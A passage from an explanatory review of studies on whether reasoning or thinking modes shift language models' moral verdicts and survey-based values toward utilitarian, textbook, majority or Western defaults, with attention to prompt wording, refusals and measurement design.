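# Explicit reasoning and the pull toward generic values in language models

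## What the claim says and how a shift is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question directly or write out some reasoning first. The reasoning usually helps on mathematics problems, but questions about morals or cooperation often have no answer key, and there the reasoning may simply lead to a different answer.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) put one such question to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The question placed it in a group of four players with 100 points each. Each player could keep the points or put them into a group project, which would double them and split the total evenly. A contribution of 100 returns 50 to each player, so a player always ends up 50 points better off by keeping the points. But each player finishes with 200 if all four contribute, and with only 100 if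 nobody does. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, and in 33 percent when it had to write fifteen steps of reasoning first.

The claim under test is that such changes have a common direction, and that a model that reasons before it answers moves toward a generic position, which may be the values of Western populations, the textbook answer or the majority view. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Does a smarter ChatGPT become more utilitarian?*, reported that more capable versions of ChatGPT gave more utilitarian answers to two famous dilemmas. A utilitarian answer here means choosing to harm one person to save several, and it does not prove that the model holds a utilitarian theory. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* claims more broadly in its abstract that models with reasoning favour choices based on consequences or rules,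 while models without it stay closer to human intuitions. However, Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched reasoning on and off in five models and found that the verdict changed in only 1 to 9 percent of scenarios. People's answers also move when they deliberate, so a shift would not be unique to models.

### The terms

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a question before answering it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so the answer depends partly on the reasoning. However, the reasoning may not be a true account of why the model answered as it did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) warn in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* that an explanation may be a rationalization fitted to the verdict.

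A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a chain of thought before answering. Examples include OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Thinking mode is a setting that makes a model reason before it answers. Turning it on or off doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's responses, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. Li and Shirado suspect that GPT-4o's generosity comes from this stage. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a mathematics problem, and rewards the model if the answer is correct. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that such tasks have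 a single correct answer, while many social questions have several defensible ones. This is one reason to expect RLVR to narrow the range of answers a model gives to those social questions.

### Three defaults that can disagree

"Generic" can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

A model has a WEIRD default if its answers are closer to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, which supply most of psychology's samples, than to those of other populations. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored the advice that models gave on personal dilemmas. Support for individual autonomy scored near the top of the scale on every dilemma, while attention to family scored below neutral on marriage and religion. If a user's parents oppose a marriage and most people in the community would put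 the family first, the WEIRD default conflicts with the local majority's view. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) both found that models lean Western even without explicit reasoning, though the second attributes much of the lean to the survey instrument. A study of reasoning therefore has to show that the lean grows when models reason.

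A textbook default is the answer that a standard theory gives. In the public goods question above, the game-theory answer is to keep the points, because that earns a player more points whatever the others do. In a population where most people contribute, the textbook answer is the opposite of the majority answer.

Textbook ethical theories can disagree about the same case. Madur asked language models whether it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge so that the body stops a trolley heading for five workers. Gemini 3 Flash endorsed pushing on the ground that it saves more lives. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 rejected it on the ground that it treats a person merely as a means, an objection that comes from Kant and is just as much a textbook answer. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that chains of thought contain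 more deontological reasons (appeals to duties and rights) than consequentialist ones, while explanations written after the answer favor consequentialist reasons. A researcher who does not name the expected theory in advance can therefore count almost any answer as a move toward the textbook.

A model shows a majority default when it gives the most common human answer more uniformly than people do. For example, if three of five people call an online post hate speech, a model that calls it hate speech every time matches the majority but doesn't reflect the other two people's view. Models can also cluster away from the most common human view. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into five value profiles. The most common profile covers 37.1 percent of people, and the rarest covers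 about 10.5 percent. Nine of the twelve models they list as closed-source frontier systems were closest to the rarest profile.

### Location and spread

Location is where a model's answers are centred, and spread is how widely they vary when the model is asked the same question many times. In a constructed example that shows why a study needs both, people split 60/40 over a question with two options, and a model picks the majority option in 65 percent of samples without reasoning and 95 percent with it. If a share *p* picks one option, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when answers split evenly.

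| | Share picking the majority option | Gap to people | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | – | 0.24 |
| Model without reasoning | 65% | 5 points | 0.2275 |
| Model with reasoning | 95% | 35 points | 0.0475 |

The favoured answer is the same in every row, so a study that records only that answer would find no effect, even though the model has gone from roughly matching human opinion to near-unanimity. Reasoning can also flip the favoured answer without changing the variance, as it would if it took the model from 65 percent to 35 percent.

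Ni and colleagues make the same point about their own measures, noting that shares of 20 and 80 percent have the same variance but reflect opposite majorities. They therefore score a model on both whether its variance is high for items that divide people and how far its share is from the human share.

To apply the same idea to many value dimensions, Zhang and colleagues treat each model's answers as a cloud of points and compare it with the clouds for human groups. The squared distance between two clouds is the squared distance between their centres plus a term for differences in their shape and size. Differences between the centres account for about 91.9 percent of the gap between models and people. The answers of 11 out of 21 representative models also vary less than those of the least varied national group.

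Measuring spread requires repeated sampling, and the number of samples varies considerably between studies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 responses per dilemma on a subset of their cases and computed normalized entropy, which is 0 when every response gives the same verdict and 1 when responses are divided evenly among all the options. In the constructed example, it would fall from 0.93 to 0.29, compared with 0.97 for people. Madur took three samples per scenario, which is enough for a majority vote but hardly enough to distinguish a 65 percent tendency from a 95 percent one.

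Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also matters. Ni and colleagues followed the developers' recommendations and sampled ordinary models at 0.7 and reasoning models at 0.6. A lower temperature narrows the range of answers on its own, though a difference of 0.1 has only a slight effect.

Reasoning does not always reduce the spread of responses. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which used models to replicate a consumer survey, found that reasoning narrowed the range, apparently because the written reasoning committed the model to a single justification. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which had models imitate individual survey respondents, found the opposite. With thinking on, the variance of responses from Gemma 4, an open Google model, rose from 0.83 to 0.93 of the human variance.

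### Four designs and what each leaves open

The cleanest comparison takes the same weights with reasoning on and off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, did this with Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to coincide when reasoning was on. Training data, model size and tokenizer cannot explain the difference, because none of them changed. (Whether the result carries over to questions without a right answer is another matter.)

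The "off" condition may still include some thinking. Madur could only turn Gemini 3 Flash down to minimal thinking. Hybrid models offer both a thinking mode and a direct-answer mode, and *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the direct-answer mode of released hybrid models as a softened form of thinking. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that a hybrid model's direct answers run much longer than those of a model trained on direct answers alone. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that later reinforcement learning, even when conducted entirely in direct-answer mode, still brings thinking behaviour into that mode. Althoubi also recounts a case in which a hosting provider accepted the thinking setting but ignored it, so both conditions produced identical output.

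All of this makes the two conditions more alike, which shrinks the measured effect. A low flip rate such as Madur's may mean that reasoning changes little, or that both conditions involved reasoning and one had only slightly more. The amount of reasoning with thinking mode on also varies between models. In Madur's data, it averaged 33 tokens per call in Claude Sonnet 4.6, about a sentence or two, and 2,639 in Qwen3.5.

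A researcher can instead ask a model that has no thinking mode to think step by step, but this changes the prompt along with the reasoning. Li and Shirado's fifteen-step condition required output in a structured format (JSON) that the direct condition did not use, and the researchers asked again whenever the number of steps was wrong. GPT-4o also wrote the list of steps itself, and one five-step list ended with an instruction to ensure self-interest. Some of the fall in cooperation may come from steps that already told the model to act in its own interest.

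Changing the prompt can substantially change a model's moral verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and varied the task format, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict or by moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed only 67.6 percent of the time, while small edits to the story flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) notes that the direct condition is also hard to apply, because some models give reasons unasked and others may not answer unless the prompt invites reasons.

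Comparing a reasoning model with a different ordinary model is the easiest design and the weakest. Althoubi notes that the two may differ in training data, post-training, tokenizer and size, so the result can't be attributed to reasoning. They may also differ in how often they refuse, which can be mistaken for a difference in values.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) re-examines a study by Pfeffer and colleagues in which 99.2 percent of answers from the reasoning model o1-mini endorsed diverting a trolley to kill one person and save five, against 41.5 percent from GPT-4o. The study's prompt named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" When Himmelreich gave GPT-4o the same prompt, 14 percent of responses were yes, 17 percent were no, and 69 percent were refusals or gave no clear answer. When he described the scenario in full, or asked whether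 pulling the lever is morally permissible, 99 to 100 percent of GPT-4o's responses were yes. For the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini, the figure was 86 to 100 percent on all these wordings. Most of the apparent ethical difference therefore came from how often GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer to the original prompt.

Refusals can also hide a difference between models. On the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini refused the original wording 86 percent of the time and endorsed pushing in 2 percent of responses. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini endorsed pushing in 71 percent of responses and o3 in 43 percent, while GPT-4o still never did. The models therefore differ even with the better prompt, though we can't conclude from this design that reasoning causes the difference.

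Turning on thinking can change whether a model refuses, even when its weights are fixed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the refuse-or-comply outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. Among the rest, three models moved toward complying and one toward refusing. Every study therefore needs to report refusals separately. Studies also need to repeat their measurements, because GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to Himmelreich's trolley prompt fell from 30 to 14 percent in nine days, although the prompt and model version stayed the same.

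The remaining design follows one model through its training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases a copy of the model after each stage. The base model only predicts text. It is then trained to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues also blocked the chain of thought in the reasoning versions, which did not make the final answers more varied. Comparing answers with and without reasoning would, on its own, have shown no effect on variety and missed that training had already narrowed the answers in both modes.

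The stages don't isolate a single change either, because each brings new data along with a new method, and what a later stage can remove depends on what an earlier one left. Blocking the chain of thought also puts a reasoning model in a situation its training did not prepare it for. Ni and colleagues use a looser version of the design, pairing RLHF models with reasoning models that share a base. The shared base rules out some differences, but any gap between the two models still reflects everything their later training changed.

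## Moral dilemmas answered with reasoning on and off

Both trolley cases trade one life for five, but they differ in how the one person dies. In the switch case, a bystander can pull a lever that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the bystander has to push a stranger into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the lever but would not push the stranger, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what, if anything, justifies the difference.

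A utilitarian who counts only lives answers yes in both the switch and footbridge cases. The Kantian objection applies only to the push, because the death on the side track is a side effect of saving the five. The footbridge case is therefore the better test of whether reasoning moves a model toward utilitarianism. In the switch case, ordinary opinion and both theories can already agree on yes, which leaves little room for reasoning to change a model's answer.

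Both cases are also famous. Madur points out that models' training data almost certainly included them, in textbooks, blogs and earlier papers, so a model may recall the standard answer instead of working one out.

### OpenAI's models and the wording of the question

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl put both cases to GPT-4o and o1-mini, 1,000 times each. They found a gap between the models on the footbridge case as well as the switch case. By their figures, which Himmelreich reprints, o1-mini endorsed pushing in 40.1 percent of responses and GPT-4o in none. o1-mini refused to answer the footbridge case in another 33.1 percent of responses. In 28 of those refusals, it treated the dilemma as a real emergency and directed the user to mental-health services. Pfeffer and colleagues wondered whether logically stronger models are generally more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic. They used a single prompt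 for each dilemma and called for a larger study.

Himmelreich's replication keeps GPT-4o and adds GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model that also answers without reasoning. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, stand in for it. Each model answered each dilemma 100 times in four wordings:

- The original names the dilemma and asks "Should I pull the lever?" or the equivalent for pushing.
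- The reversed wording asks for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No".
- The described wording sets out the whole scene without naming it.
- The neutral wording names the dilemma and asks whether the act is morally permissible.

In the switch case, reversing the options left GPT-4o answering yes 14 percent of the time. Only the described and neutral wordings raised its rate to the level of the reasoning models. Himmelreich attributes the difference to safety refusals triggered by a request for personal advice.

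That explanation covers most of the gap but not all of it. In a further variant, Himmelreich named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should you pull the lever?" GPT-4o almost stopped refusing, but it answered no 59 percent of the time and yes 38 percent. The two reasoning models said yes to the same question 96 and 100 percent of the time. On this dilemma, the reasoning models do seem to answer more consistently, and they give the same answer that GPT-4o gives when the prompt includes a full description.

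GPT-4o-mini endorsed pulling the lever in 99.2 percent of 1,000 responses to the original wording, which suggests that a model doesn't need to reason to give the utilitarian answer. But this is weak evidence, because when Himmelreich changed the question so that "yes" meant leaving the lever alone, GPT-4o-mini still answered yes 91 percent of the time. GPT-4o's answers to the described wording are better evidence for the same point.

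The footbridge results are harder to interpret. Each cell below gives the percentages of yes answers (push the stranger), no answers, and refusals or unclear answers.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 / 97 / 3 | 7 / 93 / 0 | 2 / 12 / 86 | 5 / 40 / 55 |
| Reversed | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 6 / 66 / 28 |
| Described | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 43 / 27 / 30 |
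| Neutral | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

The gap on the described wording is the replication's best evidence for a utilitarian shift. The objection about refusals doesn't apply here, because GPT-4o never refused to answer and answered "no" every time.

But the shift depends a lot on the wording. Excluding refusals, o3's answers reject pushing eight times as often as they endorse it with the original wording, but endorse it more often than not when the prompt describes the scene. Himmelreich included the description because a famous name may trigger a trained response. The o3 results fit that idea, since the original and neutral wordings both name the dilemma and both get mostly no. The o3-mini results fit it less well, since 53 percent of the answers to the neutral wording were yes.

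The two reasoning models' answers in the table also look inconsistent. Whatever a person should do is permissible, so a consistent judge would say yes to "Is it permissible?" at least as often as to "Should I?" GPT-4o-mini's answers fit this pattern, in an extreme way, but the reasoning models said yes less often to the neutral prompt, which asks about permissibility, than to the described one. This isn't a clean contradiction, because the prompts differ in more than that one phrase, but it makes it hard to credit either model with a stable utilitarian view. Himmelreich's summary is that reasoning is associated with robust answers on the switch case and more variable ones on the footbridge.

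All four models come from one company, and only a study that holds the model fixed can isolate the reasoning.

### Five models with thinking switched on and off

Madur tested 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off. Fifteen are trolley problems and similar dilemmas, such as whether a surgeon should kill one patient to save five with the organs. Twenty-five cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt treats as the foundations of morality. Ten are about current policy questions such as autonomous weapons. The remaining fifty test consistency, with ten cases phrased two ways each and ten cases in three versions that vary a person's nationality, age, income or a similar trait.

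In each answer, a model gave a yes-or-no verdict and then picked the ethical theory behind it from a list: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualism (based on principles that people could agree to) or other. Madur took the majority of the three answers in each mode and counted how often it differed between modes.

| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Stated theory changed |
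|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, the stated theory changed more often than the verdict. Madur concludes that reasoning is more likely to relabel the rationale than to change the judgment.

Some of these changes are noise. Even with the setting unchanged, the three samples differed on the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model, and on the theory in 4 to 22. A second run in the same mode would therefore also have produced some changes. Madur does not include such a run for comparison, so the table is closer to an upper limit on the effect of switching modes than to a measurement of it.

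The relabelling has no common direction either. DeepSeek's share of utilitarian labels rose from 43 to 48 percent, while its deontological share went from 46 to 47. GPT-5.5 moved toward both theories, from 30 to 34 percent utilitarian and from 41 to 43 percent deontological, and used the less common labels less often. The other three models hardly moved. Gemini, for example, used the utilitarian label about 59 percent of the time in both modes. No single model's shift is statistically significant. The models do share a narrow vocabulary. The utilitarian and deontological labels make up at least three quarters of all answers, with or without thinking.

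A label is also weak evidence about how a model reasoned. Madur searched the reasoning text for words typical of each theory, such as "greatest good" or "categorical imperative", and checked whether the theory whose words appeared most often matched the label. It did in at least 90 percent of cases for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. For GPT-5.5 the figure was 58 percent, based on fewer than half of its traces. For Claude it was 24 percent, but only 25 of its 286 traces contained any of the words, because Claude tends to make moral points in plain language.

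The most direct evidence about a shared default is how often the models agreed with each other. Without thinking, all five models gave the same verdict in 79 scenarios, and at least one gave a different one in the other 21. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree in a four-to-one split and four in a three-to-two split. In the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 pairs agreed without thinking and 6.7 with it. Agreement rose in ten of these scenarios, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. This is the expected pattern if reasoning pulls different models toward one position.

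The statistics are fragile, as Madur says. The test on the 21 cases gives p = 0.026, which is not significant after correction for the study's roughly twenty comparisons. A second measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It rose from 0.08 to 0.23 on the disputed cases, but the 95 percent interval for the change, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero.

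A further problem is that the 21 cases were selected because the models disagreed on them without thinking. Some of those disagreements were due to chance, for instance where a model was close to undecided and its three samples happened to favor the answer it usually gives less often. Agreement on these cases would therefore tend to rise in a new run even without reasoning. For the same reason, some of the unanimous cases would tend to lose their unanimity, and in four of them a single model did dissent once thinking was on. The full set of 100 scenarios is free of this selection bias, and it shows almost no convergence, with an alpha of 0.781 without thinking and 0.789 with it.

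The other large uncertainty is the amount of reasoning, which varies 80-fold between the models because each company's lightest thinking setting works differently. Claude used only a small part of its 1,024-token budget, so its 1 percent result is weak evidence of what long deliberation would do. The two models that reasoned at greatest length changed the most verdicts. Gemini reasoned for 532 tokens and changed almost none, but it also did some thinking in its "off" condition. Five models are too few to separate the effect of length from the other differences between them.

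Thinking also made the verdicts more uniform across versions of the same case. DeepSeek's verdict varied with the person's background in three of the ten triplets with thinking off, and in one with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and Claude and Gemini each stayed at one. Madur counts this as a gain in fairness, but the triplet on food theft suggests caution. With thinking off, DeepSeek excused an unemployed parent whose children had not eaten for two days and a working-class parent whose pay was late, but not a middle-class professional who simply didn't pay. These people differ in need as well as class, so giving all three the same verdict would be more consistent but not obviously fairer.

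### Verdicts and reasons can move in opposite directions

If verdicts mostly stay the same while labels change, the content of the reasoning matters. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* examined this content using 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The dilemmas follow the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's choices in such crashes, and they vary the number, age, gender, fitness and social status of the people at risk. The model reasoned step by step before deciding in one condition, and decided first and explained afterwards in the other.

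A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the stated reasons into eight consequentialist kinds (such as saving the most lives or saving those with the most life ahead) and eight deontological kinds (such as treating everyone equally, protecting the vulnerable or following the law). The score is the consequentialist share minus the deontological share, so it ranges from −1 (all reasons deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

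Explanations written after the decision scored 0.23 on average, and reasoning written before it scored 0.05. An average of 0.05 is close to an even split and leans very slightly away from deontological principles, so the paper's summary that chains of thought favour those principles is true only in comparison with the later explanations. Scores also varied widely by topic. Reasoning before the decision scored 0.36 when the two groups differed in age and −0.14 when they differed in gender. The paper suggests that people usually discuss age in terms of years of life left and gender in terms of non-discrimination.

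Reasoning before deciding made the models' choices more consequentialist, even though it made their stated reasons less so. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.64 when they decided first and 0.79 when they reasoned first.

Much of this apparent contradiction comes from how the taxonomy classifies one reason. "Every life has equal value" counts as deontological, but it is also an argument for saving five people instead of one, and the models that used it more also saved the larger group more often. The paper also suggests that a model that answers immediately may rely on learned associations about who the people are, and save one doctor over five criminals, while a model that reasons first ignores status and compares the number of lives. Under either explanation, the theory a model cites is a poor guide to what it will choose,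 and a study that looked only at the stated reasons would have got the direction of the change in behaviour wrong.

The rise from 0.64 to 0.79 is much larger than anything in Madur's data. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Many of the models were older or smaller, every question forced a choice between two groups, and the researchers repeated a question up to ten times when a model refused or answered in the wrong format.

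The same paper pairs six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models, which were prompted to think step by step. The reasoning models used more consequentialist reasons in five of the six pairs and saved the larger group more often in all six. In two pairs, both models have the same weights, because Qwen3 can run with its thinking mode on or off. With thinking on, the score for reasons rose by about 0.2 in these pairs, while the score for decisions, already above 0.9, rose by only 0.02 and 0.05. Since both models in each pair reasoned in some form, the comparison tests the effect of the kind of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces more than the effect of reasoning in general. It gives some support to Pfeffer and colleagues' suspicion, at least where the only question is how many to save.

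*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tracks ethical theories through the steps of a single answer. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 each worked through about 1,200 everyday moral scenarios in four prescribed steps: name the issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and integrate. Another model then scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories.

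At the third step, all three models leaned most toward utilitarianism, but only slightly. It received 28 to 29 points, compared with the 20 each of the five theories would get in an even split. Huang and colleagues note that the instruction to consider several perspectives may lead the models to weigh costs and benefits. At the fourth step, where the model forms its judgment, GPT-5 leaned toward duty again, Llama leaned toward virtue, and only Qwen stayed with utilitarianism.

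The leading moral theory changed at 55 to 58 percent of the transitions between steps, and only about one answer in six kept the same leading theory throughout. In a smaller experiment with six OpenAI models, the researchers varied whether the models answered in four steps or in free form, and whether they could choose their theories freely or had to use only one. The models matched the benchmarks' moral labels in 60.8 percent of cases when they worked in steps and could mix theories, and in 53 to 54 percent under the other three conditions. Structured reasoning therefore improved the match only when the models could use more than one theory. This fits poorly with the idea that reasoning works by committing a model to a single theory, though the free-form answers may well have contained reasoning too.

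Mixing theories may make a model's judgments easier to change. Huang and colleagues argued in three ways against each of 40 answers from Llama and Qwen, half of which had kept to one theory. The models reported changing or modifying their judgment in 68 percent of the exchanges about consistent answers and 88 percent of those about answers that had drifted. The gap was widest for appeals to consequences, at 40 percent for consistent answers and 80 percent for the others. Appeals to authority led to a reported change in nearly every case. The researchers didn't assign the answers to the two groups at random, so harder scenarios could have caused both the drifting and the changes in judgment.

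### More than one textbook

*Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, compared models' quick, intuitive answers with reasoned ones on taboo cases, trolley problems and conflicts between principles for AI systems. It makes the boldest claim of this group, that reasoning leads models to consequentialist or rule-based choices. It also found that the reasoned choices sometimes sacrificed autonomy and privacy.

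The phrase "consequentialist or rule-based" is a problem because it fits either answer to the footbridge case. The claim can still be true in a looser sense, if reasoning makes models apply some explicit principle where people go by feeling. But it doesn't specify which principle, so it can't be used to predict how a given verdict will change.

A strong default can exist without any reasoning. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small and medium-sized models on 90 dilemmas, asking for an action first and a justification second. The benchmark scores choices against ranked lists of rules, weighted so that each rule outweighs all the lower ones combined. One list begins with minimizing the number of humans harmed. Another, named after dual-process theories of human moral judgment, puts that rule second and begins with not harming a human directly. With no list in the prompt,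 nine of the ten models scored highest on this second list, which the paper calls a deontological default.

The nine-out-of-ten figure deserves less weight than the paper gives it, because it relies on ranking one model's scores across different lists. Singh and colleagues themselves warn that these scores are not comparable, since the lists contain different numbers and kinds of rules, and some are easier for a safety-trained model to satisfy.

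Their behavioural results are firmer. All ten models chose to pull the lever in more than 90 percent of runs on the switch case. On the footbridge case, nine of the ten chose inaction in more than half of their runs, even when the prompt told them to put the number of lives first. The models stopped following that instruction altogether when saving five meant throwing someone out of a lifeboat or killing a patient for organs. The arithmetic is the same in all four cases, but the agent kills more directly in some than in others. Most people draw a similar line, so this default could equally count as the majority view.

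Singh and colleagues suspect that the models have learned which outputs safety training penalizes rather than a principle about using people as means. That would also explain why the instruction had so little effect. The study did not switch reasoning on and off. It also counted a refusal as choosing inaction, which matters mainly for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that refused 19 percent of prompts. The other models refused less than 2.6 percent.

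A third principle appears in dilemmas where no choice saves more lives than another. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, adapted a study of human participants in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients are alike in every relevant respect, including their prospects after surgery, except that patient B's smoking, drinking or drug use may have contributed to the illness. Among people, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to patient A, and most of the rest chose to allocate it at random. The models chose random allocation in 82.6 percent of trials. They also rated deciding by patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

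Seven of the twelve models ran both with and without thinking. They chose at random in 81.5 percent of trials with thinking off and 88.0 percent with it on. Two models account for most of the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the kidney to patient A in 32.8 percent of trials without thinking and 1.7 percent with it, and for GPT-5.4-mini the figure fell from 58.9 to 46.1 percent. The other five favoured patient A in at most 5 percent of trials in either mode, so their rates had little room to fall.

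On a five-point scale, thinking raised the models' agreement that patient B was responsible for the disease by 0.36 points, and that B was responsible for missing out on the kidney by 0.56. Both changes brought the models closer to the human ratings, but thinking also moved their decision away from the human one. Whether reasoning made the models more or less human-like therefore depends on which question a study asked.

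To see how the models related responsibility to their choice, Hosseini and colleagues collected reasoning from five configurations with thinking enabled. In 279 trials the model held patient B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97 percent of these, the text acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside on grounds of fairness. The researchers sorted the texts by keyword search. For the two GPT models, the text was an explanation written on request, because OpenAI does not reveal the original chain of thought. The 97 percent figure is better evidence of how the models justify the choice than of what caused it.

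The earlier questions in a conversation evidently strengthened the preference for random choice. When each question came in a fresh conversation, random choice fell from 83 to 64 percent, though it remained the most common answer.

Equal treatment regardless of fault is a textbook position in medical ethics. It differs from the utilitarian answer, from the Kantian objection to using people as means, and from the majority view, since most participants chose patient A. Those participants were mostly Western and educated, so equal treatment is not simply a WEIRD default either. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on which side is right.

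Across these studies, models seem to have several textbook answers, and which one they give depends more on the structure of the case than on whether reasoning is on. They count lives when the harm is indirect, usually refuse when the agent must kill with its own hands, and draw lots when the candidates differ only in blame. The same division appeared within one kind of dilemma in the study of self-driving cars, where more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when they were equal. Reasoning can strengthen the answer that a case already tends to produce, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The main exception is the described footbridge case, where the evidence comes from comparing different models.

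The kidney study includes some of the newest models in this group of experiments, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4, all released in 2026. In the trials that recorded reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose at random every time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 97 percent of trials, while the three lighter models averaged 72 percent. Most of that gap comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which chose at random in 41 percent of trials, compared with 87 and 89 percent for the other two. If stronger models do favor equal chances more consistently, reasoning may have even less disagreement to remove in later models, but five configurations are little evidence for that prediction.

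## Value surveys: does reasoning move answers toward Western populations?

The human participants in the kidney study were mostly Western, so a model whose answers move toward theirs could be moving toward Western people or toward people in general. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires answers from people in many countries. Researchers usually get them from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about religion, family, trust and politics since 1981.

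### How a survey places a model among countries

Researchers give the model survey questions with the same answer options that people had, then score its answers as if it were another respondent. The best-known scoring method is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values.

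Ten survey measures determine a respondent's position. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the scales for most of them. People rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their lives and how justifiable they find abortion and homosexuality. They also say whether they are happy, trust other people or would sign a petition. Saying that God matters little and that abortion is often justifiable places a respondent closer to the secular end, while trusting other people, signing petitions and accepting homosexuality places them closer to self-expression.

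*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* computes coordinates from the average answers of 88 countries, with every question put on a common scale. It uses principal component analysis to find the two combinations of questions, PC₁ and PC₂, along which the countries differ most, then rescales them to match the published map: x = 1.81 · PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 · PC₂ − 0.01. The model's ten answers go through the same formula. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a simpler rule that weights the components of each axis equally. Both papers score people and models the same way, so any gap between them comes from their answers.

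Western countries are spread across a region of the map. Sweden is near the secular, self-expressive corner, while the United States is much more traditional. If reasoning makes a model's answers more WEIRD, turning it on while keeping everything else the same should move the model's position toward this region.

The map compares averages, and a model can match a country's averages without resembling its people. People who give a particular answer to one question also tend to give particular answers to others. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) therefore proposes a measure of whether a model's answers correlate with one another the way people's do.

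### The Western lean without reasoning

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* put the ten questions to twelve models and told them to give only an answer, without reasoning. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all landed in its self-expressive half. GPT-4o scored (3.66, 0.18), close to the average of (3.35, 0.50) that an earlier study found for OpenAI's models. But some positions don't resemble any Western country's. Two small Qwen models gave such secular answers that their positions were beyond the top of the paper's chart.

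The direction in which the models lean as a group is more reliable than the position of any one model. For each model and question, the paper compared how much the models differed from each other with the noise, which is the variation in answers between random seeds plus the variation between wordings. The noise was larger in 42 percent of cases. Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

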